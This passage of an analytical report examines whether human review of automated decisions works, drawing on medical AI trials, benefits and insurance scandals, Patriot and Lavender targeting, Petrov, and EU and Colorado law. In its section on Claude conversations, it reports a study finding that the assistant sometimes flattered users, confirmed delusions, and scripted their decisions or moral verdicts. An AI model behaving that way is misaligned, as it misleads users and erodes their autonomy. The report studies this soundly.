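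The hotline result is more encouraging than the experiments in which wrong advice more than halved inexperienced radiologists' accuracy, but it is consistent with the experiment in which people accepted more wrong suggestions when rejecting them took extra work. It suggests that benefits officers may catch many wrong scores if they can see the original documents and have enough time to read them, which they don't at four minutes per file.

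### Doctors with and without the software

Large trials in working clinics show benefits from AI advice. Sánchez describes the MASAI trial, in which 105,934 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme had their scans read either in the standard way, by two readers, or with AI support. Screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard reading, and reduced reading work by 44%. Cancers that appeared between screenings, a possible sign that readers were missing more, were no more common with AI support. Experiments with wrong mammogram labels don't contradict these results, because the suggestions in them were wrong far more often than in clinical use. Readers can be very susceptible to a system's errors and still do better with one that seldom makes them.

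A hospital can't assume that its AI system works well. Hundreds of US hospitals installed the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had independently evaluated it. When researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time, so even a doctor who ignored a false alert would have had trouble telling how poorly the model performed overall.

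Theories of gradual loss predict that skills fade when people rely on a system, and researchers have tested this directly in colonoscopy. The doctor looks for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Software that marks suspicious spots on the video raised this rate from 40.4% to 54.8% in one trial and from 20.3% to 29.1% in another.

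In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues looked at what happens when the software is off. The study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started using such software routinely. The researchers compared examinations done without the software in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

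| | Examinations without AI | Adenomas found in | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |

The 6-percentage-point fall has a 95% confidence interval of 1.6 to 10.5 points. At the earlier rate, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 184 of the 648 later patients, or 39 more than they did.

A before-and-after comparison can't show that the software caused this. The later patients may have been healthier in ways the records don't capture, and the two periods fell at different times of year. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the differences they could measure, and the association remained. A comparison group of doctors who never got the software would have helped, because a seasonal change would have affected them too. Even if the software was the cause, the doctors may not have lost any skill. They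 may have searched less carefully because they were used to having prompts, and that habit could wear off after a few weeks without them.

Nobody seems to have confirmed or refuted the result yet. Sánchez searched the medical literature up to August 2026 and found no other study that directly measured unaided performance after exposure to AI. The search excluded preprints, and a single author chose which studies to include, so it could have missed one. An eye-tracking experiment with ten British breast-screening readers offers indirect support for the idea that people search less carefully when they expect prompts. The readers found 39% of the cancers that the AI failed to mark, compared with 71% when they worked without AI. The experiment measured what readers missed while using AI, so it doesn't show whether they lose skill lastingly.

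If the 6-point loss is real and the software still adds 9 to 14 points when it is on, a clinic would find more adenomas overall as long as it used the software in more than about 30% to 40% of examinations. The loss would fall on patients examined without the software, for instance during a breakdown or after the doctor moves to a poorer hospital. A clinic that relies on doctors to catch what the software misses would also have a weaker safeguard than the doctors' earlier records suggest.

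### Private conversations with Claude

People who ask a chatbot about their own lives have no manager or deadline pushing them to accept its answer. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied how people use AI in this setting in *Who's in Charge?*, using 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could disempower users by distorting their beliefs, replacing their value judgments, or leading them to act against their own values. Most of their definitions concern the risk of disempowerment, because researchers can seldom tell from a transcript what a person values or does afterwards.

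One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model then rated each kind of risk in the remaining conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. The researchers also looked for signs that harm had already happened, such as expressions of regret or actions based on a false belief.

| Kind of risk | Example of a severe case | Most common form | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
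|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted beliefs | Claude confirms a delusion | Flattering agreement with what the user already thinks | 0.048% |
| Distorted value judgments | The user relies on Claude for moral judgments in general | Verdicts on other people's character | None found |
| Distorted actions | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | Complete scripts for the user to send or say | 0.018% |

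Severe cases were rare. The most common, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Sharma and colleagues point out that at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The average understates the risk for people who discuss personal matters. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of all use.

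The exact rates are uncertain because severe cases are so rare. In the researchers' checks, over 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the model had wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of those 1,140 would be mistakes. The first filter also missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations, which is an error in the other direction.

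Users usually invited the influence. They asked "am I wrong?" or "what should I do?" and rarely argued with Claude's definite answers. Some users sent Claude's romantic messages word for word and then asked what to say next, dozens of times in one conversation. A few came back with regrets, saying things like "it wasn't me". But someone who copies out a message ending a relationship may have decided on the breakup weeks earlier and only wanted help with the wording. Sharma and colleagues accept that deferring to someone isn't harmful in itself, and it isn't always clear from their transcripts whether Claude made a decision or only helped with it.

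Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk. These ratings come from a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate. The subject could explain part of the difference, if people rate personal conversations more warmly than coding sessions. Users can also rate a message drafted by the AI before they have sent it and seen the recipient's reply. Still, the finding is similar to that of the experiment in which most people called advisers helpful even when the advisers had secretly steered them towards a worse option.

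Developers use the ratings to train models, so if people prefer answers that settle a question for them, training will tend to produce more such answers. Sharma and colleagues found that even a scoring model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses sometimes scored the riskier response higher. Among rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe risk rose between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. The researchers can't say why. The mix of people giving ratings may have changed, or users may have come to trust AI more.

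Complaints would be no better than ratings at revealing the worst cases. Some users ended a relationship, confronted supposed conspirators or took other real steps because of a false belief that Claude had endorsed. Most of them expressed no regret in the conversation and continued to hold the belief.

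## Case reports from benefit agencies, insurers and armed forces

Ratings from individual users may reveal little, but lawyers, journalists and auditors who pursued complaints have exposed some very large failures. Case records show which official could have said no and what happened to the people who tried. These records can't be used to estimate how often such failures happen, because people usually investigate a system only after something has gone badly wrong.

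Three of the six systems in the table followed rules that people had written, and three based their outputs on patterns in past data.

| Case | What the system produced | Type | Time for human review |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS, Michigan, 2013–2015 | Findings of benefit fraud | Fixed rules | None in fully automatic cases |
| Dutch childcare benefits, from 2013 | Risk scores that selected applications for checking | Learned model | No reliable figure |
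| nH Predict, United States, from 2019 | Predicted length of a nursing-facility stay | Learned from past patients | No reliable figure |
| Patriot, Iraq war, 2003 | Labels identifying objects as missiles | Fixed rules | About a minute for the first aircraft |
| Lavender, Gaza, from 2023 | Scores for suspected militants | Learned model | About 20 seconds, by sources' account |
| Soviet missile warning, 1983 | Alerts of American launches | Fixed rules | A few minutes |

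### Michigan's MiDAS

In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. The system compared what claimants had told the agency with wage records from employers. If the two didn't match, it sent the claimant a questionnaire, and if no satisfactory answer arrived within ten days, it could issue a finding of fraud. According to Bridge Michigan, its designers meant it to work without human oversight. These automatic findings didn't need an official's approval, so officials had no chance to reject them. The claimant then had to repay the money, plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, and the state could take the repayment and the penalty from wages and tax refunds.

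The most common mistake was spreading a quarter's wages evenly over its 13 weeks. The agency did this because it had quarterly wage figures, but people claim benefits by the week. If a woman earned $5,200 in the first five weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other eight, averaging would make it look as if she had earned $400 every week, including the eight in which she truthfully reported no wages. In *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017), the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency attributed 72% of the reversals in its review to this practice, which the US Department of Labor had since disallowed. An official could have spotted the error by asking the employer for weekly figures, although the agency said employers often didn't supply them.

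Claimants could object, but many had stopped checking their online accounts once they were back at work and never saw the questionnaire. Those who heard from the agency often couldn't tell what they were accused of. FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016) reports that the state's auditor general told the agency to explain its accusations better.

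Claimants' lawyers and local reporters exposed the errors, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making automatic fraud decisions that August. According to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016), the system had flagged 53,633 cases in less than two years, and 93% of those the state had reviewed by then were wrong. The agency's later director, Julia Dale (2023), cited the same error rate when she defended spending $78 million on a replacement.

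The 93% figure covers only the first cases the state reviewed. Robert Charette's 2018 article in *IEEE Spectrum*, *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System*, gives figures for the completed review. The state found errors in 85% of 40,195 fully automatic findings and in 44% of 22,589 findings in which staff played some part. Human involvement may therefore have prevented many errors, though the two groups of cases could have differed in other ways. Even so, 44% is a terrible error rate. Staff who relied on the same quarterly averages would have repeated the computer's mistake, however carefully they read the file.

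The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) reported more than $20.8 million in refunds. In 2022, the state agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action. By then, some of those involved had waited more than seven years, and a refund couldn't reverse a bankruptcy or an eviction.

### The Dutch childcare-benefits affair

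The Dutch tax authority pays parents childcare benefit in advance and reclaims any excess later. In 2013, it began using a risk-classification model to choose which applications officials should check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a self-learning model that was trained on earlier applications and gave each new one a risk score. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant was Dutch. The Dutch data protection authority ruled in 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

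The model scored applications but did not stop anyone's payments. An official examined the applications with the highest scores and could clear them. But according to Amnesty, the official got no explanation of the score. Without knowing why an application is considered suspicious, an official can't easily show that the suspicion is unfounded.

Most of the financial harm came from a rule that officials applied after an application had been selected. If parents couldn't prove they had paid a small part of their childcare costs, the authority often demanded the whole year's benefit back. Families could owe tens of thousands of euros over a missing document. Officials believed the law left them no choice, and the highest administrative court agreed until October 2019. Fraud teams also stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used the same childminding agency, before establishing whether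 each parent had done anything wrong.

The affair is therefore weaker evidence about AI than its reputation suggests. The model influenced who came under suspicion, and the nationality indicator made that selection unfair. Random selection would have spread suspicion more evenly, but officials would still have ruined families by applying the all-or-nothing rule.

At least one official, the tax authority lawyer Sandra Palmen, objected. She wrote in a 2017 memo that the authority had wronged one group of parents and should compensate them. Her superiors did not follow the advice, and the public learned of the memo only in 2020. Parents who filed objections often waited far beyond the legal time limit for an answer.

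The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017, and the parents' lawyer, Eva González Pérez, kept pursuing their cases. Journalists at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws, together with two members of parliament, then forced the release of more facts. In December 2020, a parliamentary committee published *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice"), which found failures by officials, ministers, lawmakers and judges. Many of these people could have stopped the demands, but each could point to a law, a court ruling or an instruction that seemed to settle the matter.

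### UnitedHealth's nH Predict

Medicare Advantage is US public health insurance, mostly for people aged 65 and over, provided through private companies. After leaving hospital, some patients need a few weeks in a skilled nursing facility, and the insurer decides how long it will pay. The insurer UnitedHealth manages this care through its subsidiary naviHealth. naviHealth's tool, nH Predict, compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates how much they will recover, how long they will stay and where they will go afterwards. The exact method isn't public.

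According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, including nurses and physical therapists, can approve care but can't deny it. When a coordinator is unsure, the company says, the case goes to one of about 122 physicians, who apply Medicare's criteria to the individual patient. It says that only these physicians deny coverage and that they don't rely on nH Predict, but it acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help choose when to review a patient's stay.

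The health news site STAT reported that naviHealth told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the length an algorithm projected, and later within 1%, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *STAT's "Denied by AI" series a model of solid investigative journalism* (2024). Physician reviewers deferred to the algorithm even when employees argued that a patient needed more time. Employees who departed from the predictions could lose their jobs, according to STAT's summary in the Online Journalism Awards' *Denied by AI*.

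A 1% target leaves very little room for judgment. Suppose a coordinator has 40 patients with an average predicted stay of 17 days, or 680 days in total. If the target applies to the total, the margin is about a week, which a single patient's extended stay could use up. The coordinator could still recommend more time for any patient, but could seldom do so without shortening someone else's stay.

The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024) describes a patient for whom the tool projected 16.6 days of care. The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage on day 17. The prediction may have decided the case, or it may have only set the date of a review in which a physician judged the patient ready to leave. To tell which, a researcher would need many cases, including patients whose records clearly supported a longer stay than the tool had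 predicted.

The subcommittee also found that UnitedHealthcare, the group's insurance business, denied 1.4% of requests for admission to nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6% in 2022, the first full year naviHealth handled them. The company says nH Predict never decided admissions, and the company was introducing other automated tools in the same period. Denials rose in a test of one of these tools, and in its minutes the company attributed this to evidence that reviewers had previously missed. The increase from 2019 to 2022 is therefore a reason to investigate nH Predict, but it doesn't show that the tool caused the increase.

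More recent figures suggest that many admission denials were wrong, whatever the cause. In a July 2026 letter, two members of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations (2026) cited a federal inspector's finding that UnitedHealthcare reversed 99.7% of the admission denials that patients or their doctors appealed. According to the American Hospital Association, the inspector also found that naviHealth denied 14% of requests, compared with 11% for insurers that handled requests internally and 9% for other contractors. These figures are from June 2024. UnitedHealth says coordinators stopped using nH Predict in admission reviews in May 2023, so the figures aren't evidence about the tool, but they do show that having a human sign every denial gave patients little protection.

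The lawsuit's best-known claim, that the algorithm has "a 90% error rate" (InsuranceNewsNet, *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*), also needs careful interpretation. Zachary (2026), in *Your Denial Doesn't Have to Be Correct*, explains that the plaintiffs allege more than 90% of denials were reversed when patients appealed. If patients appeal ten of 1,000 denials and win nine, the reversal rate is 90%, but no one knows whether the other 990 denials were correct. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, though some with equally strong cases are too ill to try. Michigan's figures are more informative because the state reviewed cases whether or not the claimant had appealed.

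An appeal also takes time, and meanwhile a patient in a nursing facility must either go home or stay and risk having to pay. The senators asked UnitedHealthcare how many patients had won an appeal and then received another notice ending their coverage, which suggests that winning an appeal may not protect coverage for long.

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) accepts that medical records show Lokken had a fractured leg and ankle in 2022, that Lokken's side appealed, and that the insurer didn't cover the care provided after the denial. It denies wrongdoing.

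In February 2025, a judge dismissed most of the claims against UnitedHealth because federal Medicare law overrides them. The surviving claims rest on the insurance contract, in which the company said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions. In March 2026, Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works, whether its designers meant it to replace physicians' decisions, and how the company evaluated and paid its coordinators (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Order*, 2026). She did not require UnitedHealth to produce the source code, and she did not decide whether the tool had made coverage decisions.

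No court had resolved that question by late 2026. When UnitedHealth filed its answer in September, no court had allowed the plaintiffs to sue on behalf of a class of patients. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, had set deadlines of 31 December 2026 for requesting that permission and December 2027 for the case to be ready for trial. But at a September hearing, Elkins (2026) extended one deadline and asked both sides to propose new dates for others. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Texas attorney general investigates UnitedHealth over care denials*, reports that the state's attorney general is also investigating the company for possible breaches of consumer law.

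### Patriot missiles and friendly aircraft

Crews of Patriot batteries, which shoot down missiles and aircraft, may have a minute to contest the computer's output, while a nursing-facility patient has days to contest a denial. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission, killing both crew members.

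Britain's Ministry of Defence published its inquiry in 2004. The Patriot's computer had labelled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, because the aircraft's flight path met fixed criteria for such missiles. The criteria were broad because they covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado should also have sent a signal identifying it as friendly, but the equipment had probably failed.

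The Patriot crew had the authority to hold fire. But they believed a missile was heading for them, they had about a minute to act, and some of their communications equipment hadn't arrived, so it was hard to check with anyone else. Their training had concentrated on recognising threats and covered little about recognising false alarms. The inquiry thought that if they had waited, the computer would probably have changed the label. Waiting would have saved the Tornado, but it could have killed the Patriot crew if the label had been right.

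On 2 April, another battery shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Nathan White. Paul Scharre describes the sequence in *Army of None* (2018). The computer displayed a ballistic missile that didn't exist, and the officer in charge ordered the launchers to be made ready but didn't intend to fire yet. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready. In terms of the levels of automation, the officer acted as if the system would wait for approval, when it would fire unless someone vetoed it.

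In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, criticised this largely automatic way of operating and recommended giving operators more control. It noted that crews had learned to trust the software. The system was automated because people may be too slow to respond to a large missile attack, but automatic operation is dangerous when most of the objects in the sky are friendly aircraft.

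The military knew about both errors almost at once because the aircraft didn't come back, but a benefits office gets no such signal when it wrongly refuses a claim.

### The reported use of Lavender

Outsiders know much less about Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to select people to bomb in Gaza. No independent inquiry has tested the main account, an April 2024 investigation by the journalist Yuval Abraham for *+972 Magazine* and the Hebrew site Local Call. Abraham based it on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

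According to the officers, Lavender learned the characteristics of known militants and then looked for them in the rest of the population. Fortune (2024) reports that Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, and that its list of potential targets reached 37,000 people at one point. The officers said the army knew the system was right only about 90% of the time. Fortune could not verify their accounts.

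An officer could reject a name chosen by Lavender. But Longreads' *Lavender* (2024) quotes a source who spent about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the person was male. The source described people as a "rubber stamp" for the machine. The army reportedly did not require officers to examine why Lavender had chosen someone or the underlying intelligence. Another officer, quoted by Common Dreams, said a person had to verify the target "for just a few seconds".

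If nine in ten of the 37,000 people on the list were militants, 3,700 were not. A check that the target is male would exclude only the women among them. At 20 seconds each, reviewing all the names would take about 206 hours. Forty officers working full time could have reviewed every name for ten minutes in about a month. Ten minutes might still be too little to establish who someone is, but the calculation suggests the pace was partly a choice.

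The army disputes this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence. The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza* quotes the army's statement that analysts "must conduct independent examinations" to verify that targets meet the definitions in international law. The same article cites an earlier report in which an Israeli intelligence official called human review of every AI-generated target "not feasible at all".

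Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that in both accounts, software brings together data about a person and a human then approves or rejects the target. The accounts disagree about what the human does before deciding. An army can require independent examinations while its officers spend 20 seconds on each name, so the rule doesn't refute the officers' testimony, but that testimony can't establish how common the practice was. Records of how long analysts spent on each target, which material they opened and how often they rejected a name would help to settle the question, but the army hasn't published any.

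*The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue contributed to hurried review. If the officers' account is right, pressure seems the most important, since an officer who reviews a target in 20 seconds because commanders want more targets won't become more careful just by learning about automation bias.

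Errors are also harder to correct here than in the civil cases. Claimants whom MiDAS wrongly accused could eventually appeal, but people on a target list don't know they are on it and can't object after a strike. The alleged errors became public only because officers spoke to a journalist.

### Petrov and the false missile warning

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet command centre south of Moscow, where computers processed signals from satellites that watched for missile launches in the United States. The computers reported one launch and then four more, and rated the reliability of the warning as very high. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the flames of rocket engines.

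David Hoffman interviewed Petrov for *The Washington Post* in 1999 and returned to the case in *The Dead Hand* (2009). Petrov knew several things that the computers did not take into account:

- An American first strike would probably involve hundreds of missiles, because five would leave the Soviet Union able to retaliate.
- The satellite system was new and had gone into service with known faults.
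- The operators who watched the satellites' pictures could not see any missiles.

Ground radar showed nothing either, but this was only weak evidence of a false alarm, because missiles launched from America would not yet have come over the horizon. Petrov later said that the odds had seemed about even, so his decision was part reasoning and part guess. It also helped that he was an engineer who knew the system well. He considered whether the warning made sense as part of a war, while the program could only compare light signals with fixed criteria.

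Petrov could not launch missiles, and a report of a real attack would have gone to more senior people, who could also have doubted it, so we can't be sure that he prevented a nuclear war. But his report of a false alarm spared Soviet leaders from having to decide within minutes how to respond, at a time of extreme tension. Three weeks earlier, Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner, killing all 269 people on board.

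This case, often cited as proof that a human must be able to refuse, shows that a person can be right when a machine is wrong, but it is almost no evidence of how often that happens. Even if only one officer in 20 would have called the warning false, there was a 5% chance that such an officer would be on duty that night, so a single success can't rule out reliability that low. To be 95% confident that officers would reject more than 95% of false warnings, we would need about 59 successes in a row under comparable conditions.

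We would also have to choose the cases without knowing how they ended. People remember Petrov because the refusal succeeded. If an officer had passed on a false warning and a nuclear war had followed, there might be no record of the case. The case also does not show that Petrov could have recognised a real attack, since an officer who dismissed every warning would have been right that night too.

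The Soviet military did not reward Petrov's decision at the time. Hoffman reports that investigators reprimanded him for not keeping the log up to date during the alarm. An organisation that punishes people who correctly overrule a system will probably see fewer people do so next time.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when an automated system fails, its human operator can absorb the blame and so protect the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. One example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where many people blamed the operators even though the control panel had misled them about whether a valve was closed.

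The idea applies only if the nearest human had little control over the outcome and others still placed most of the blame on that person. These two claims can be tested separately.

The first claim fits the Tornado case well, because the Patriot crew had a minute to act, a wrong label for the aircraft and no easy way to check it. The second fits poorly, at least in the official record. The British inquiry pointed to the classification criteria, the training, the communications and the aircraft's own identification equipment, rather than treating the crew's decision to fire as the whole explanation.

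The Dutch affair fits Elish's account even less well. Officials had little discretion, but the blame eventually went to people far above them, and the whole government resigned in January 2021. The resignation affected ministers less than it might have, because an election was due two months later and the prime minister, Mark Rutte, stayed in office afterwards. For years before then, the tax authority had treated parents as fraudsters, although they had even less control over the system than the officials did. Elish wrote about operators, but in benefit systems the blame may fall on the claimants accused of fraud.

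These two tests are biased, because both cases led to thorough public inquiries, which tend to look beyond the nearest human operator. Operators may well take the blame more often when nobody investigates. The nH Predict lawsuit could become a better test, because UnitedHealth argues in its defence that its physicians made every denial themselves.

### What states have said about human control of force

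The United States has had a policy on autonomous weapons since 2012. Under the 2023 version, Defense Department Directive 3000.09, designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve each attack. The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation, and a commander can exercise that judgment before an attack, when deciding where and when to switch the system on. The directive requires senior officials to review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but exempts some that defend against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision.

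A Patriot battery in automatic mode could therefore comply with the policy. An American version of Lavender could too, because the directive covers weapons, and a program that recommends names to an officer isn't a weapon. Even a 20-second review by the officer would satisfy a requirement for a human decision.

AI suppliers can also affect how their models can be used. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) discuss a dispute in which the Pentagon treated Anthropic as a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about restrictions on using its models for autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. They want the state to control such limits and to be able to replace any supplier's model. This would protect a government from a company that changes its terms during a war. It would also remove a party that could refuse, which matters more if AI has already taken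 over the work of soldiers who could refuse orders.

The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, have made a narrower commitment on nuclear weapons. When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024, both governments published statements affirming that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. It was the first time they had said this jointly. The statements were not a treaty and included no way for either country to check what the other was doing.

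The commitment also covers only the final decision. Petrov worked at an earlier stage, judging whether a warning was real. If AI did that job and reported an attack with high confidence, a president with a few minutes to respond would still formally make the decision. The 2024 statements don't address whether the president could reasonably reject the report.

Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports on talks about AI between Donald Trump and Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account said that AI should remain "always under human control". Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) reports a more specific claim by the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, that the leaders had agreed humans must always be involved in military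 decisions made with AI. Such a commitment would go well beyond nuclear weapons, but no written statement released after the talks included it. Nobody outside the talks can therefore tell whether "involved" would require an officer to examine the evidence for each target or only to approve a name.

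## Legal tests of whether a human made the decision

Laws on hiring, credit and benefits have to specify how much a person must do before a decision counts as human, a question the Shenzhen talks left open. Lawmakers have set very different thresholds, partly because the consequences of crossing them differ. Organisations in the European Union generally may not leave an important decision about someone to a machine, while companies in Colorado may, but they have to tell the person and offer a review.

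### Article 22 and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then the organisation must have safeguards, which for contracts and consent include the chance to have a human step in and to contest the result.

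An organisation could try to avoid a rule on "solely" automated decisions by paying someone to sign whatever the software proposes. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in guidelines they finalised in 2018. Under the guidelines, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and routine approval doesn't count as human involvement.

The Court of Justice of the European Union, the EU's highest court, first interpreted Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. SCHUFA is a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. It told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said it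 only supplied information and lenders made the decisions.

The court went through three conditions. There had to be a decision, it had to be solely automated, and it had to affect OQ significantly.

The GDPR doesn't define "decision", but its preamble says that a decision may include a "measure". The court concluded that "decision" was broad enough to cover the calculation of a score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated. To assess the score's effect, the court relied on the referring German court's finding that when a consumer applied for a loan, a low score led the bank to refuse "in almost all cases". The court held that the score played a determining role because lenders drew strongly on it, and that producing it was therefore itself an automated decision.

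The court also wanted to close a gap in protection. People subject to an automated decision can demand meaningful information about the logic behind it. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to give OQ this information, and the bank generally would not have it.

The court avoided the problem of the nominal signature by locating the decision at the credit agency, where no human looks at the individual case. It therefore didn't have to say how carefully a bank employee must think for a decision to count as human. But whether the agency has made a decision then depends on what its customers do. Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), a commentary by the legal scholar Nathan Genicot, points out that the same score could be a decision when one bank uses it as its only criterion but not when another weighs it with other evidence. The agency has to inform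 people before it processes their data, but at that point it may not know how buyers will use the score.

A refusal rate is also imperfect evidence of reliance, since a careful loan officer might have her own good reasons to refuse nearly everyone with a low score. It is unclear how far the judgment applies when one organisation calculates the score and makes the final decision, as in the benefits office. The court was worried that when two companies were involved, a person might not get the information from either. With only one organisation, the dispute is more likely to be about what its staff did.

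### Uber and symbolic review

Drivers in the Netherlands took Uber to court over accounts it had deactivated for suspected fraud, and the two sides disputed whether humans had made those decisions. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's explanation that employees in a specialist team had made them. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed, finding that for some of the drivers the human role had been little more than symbolic. Uber hadn't shown, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. In practice, a company that relies on human involvement as a defence has to be able to prove it.

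In August 2026, the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000. According to *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026), Uber's software temporarily blocked drivers when it detected suspected fraud and permanently removed some whose customer ratings stayed low. The authority found that these decisions were fully automated and that Uber had not told drivers this. The case began with 171 French drivers. Uber is appealing and says that people are now involved and that drivers can challenge a deactivation.

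Hennis, a compliance consultant, suggests that reviewers should overrule the system often enough to prove they can. That is sensible if the system makes many mistakes, but a good reviewer would rarely disagree with a very accurate system. A company could also fake compliance by reversing a few decisions at random.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. The new text would replace the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with a list of situations in which organisations may make them. A company, such as an online lender, could also automate a decision that is necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The proposal would keep the word "solely" and leave most of SCHUFA's reasoning in place. It needs approval from the European Parliament and the member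 states. They reached a deal on the package's separate AI bill in May 2026, but that bill doesn't change Article 22.

### Article 14 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act regulates how companies build and use AI systems, whether or not a human makes the final decision. It classes many systems for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can, as far as is appropriate:

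- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two competent people must generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

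Most of this concerns what overseers are able to do. An employer could meet Article 14 with a recruiter who has never rejected a recommendation, as long as she was able to reject one. The article sets no minimum time per case. Its mention of automation bias is welcome but offers weak protection, since being aware of a bias doesn't remove it. Wrong advice misled the doctors in Pakistan even after they had been trained to evaluate AI output.

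Article 14 was due to apply from August 2026. The May 2026 deal moved the date to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Colorado's presumption

Colorado's first AI law, passed in 2024, covered any system that was a "substantial factor" in an important decision, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). It never took effect, and in May 2026 the state replaced it with *Senate Bill 26-189*, which covers technology used to "materially influence" decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and public benefits.

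An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking, scoring or recommending. Companies may let the technology decide, but they must give notice that they use it. If the result is bad for the person, the company has 30 days to explain what role the technology played. The person can then ask for "meaningful human review", as far as that is commercially reasonable. The statute defines this review more strictly than Article 14 does. The reviewer must have training and the authority to override, consider the relevant primary evidence, and "not default to the system output".

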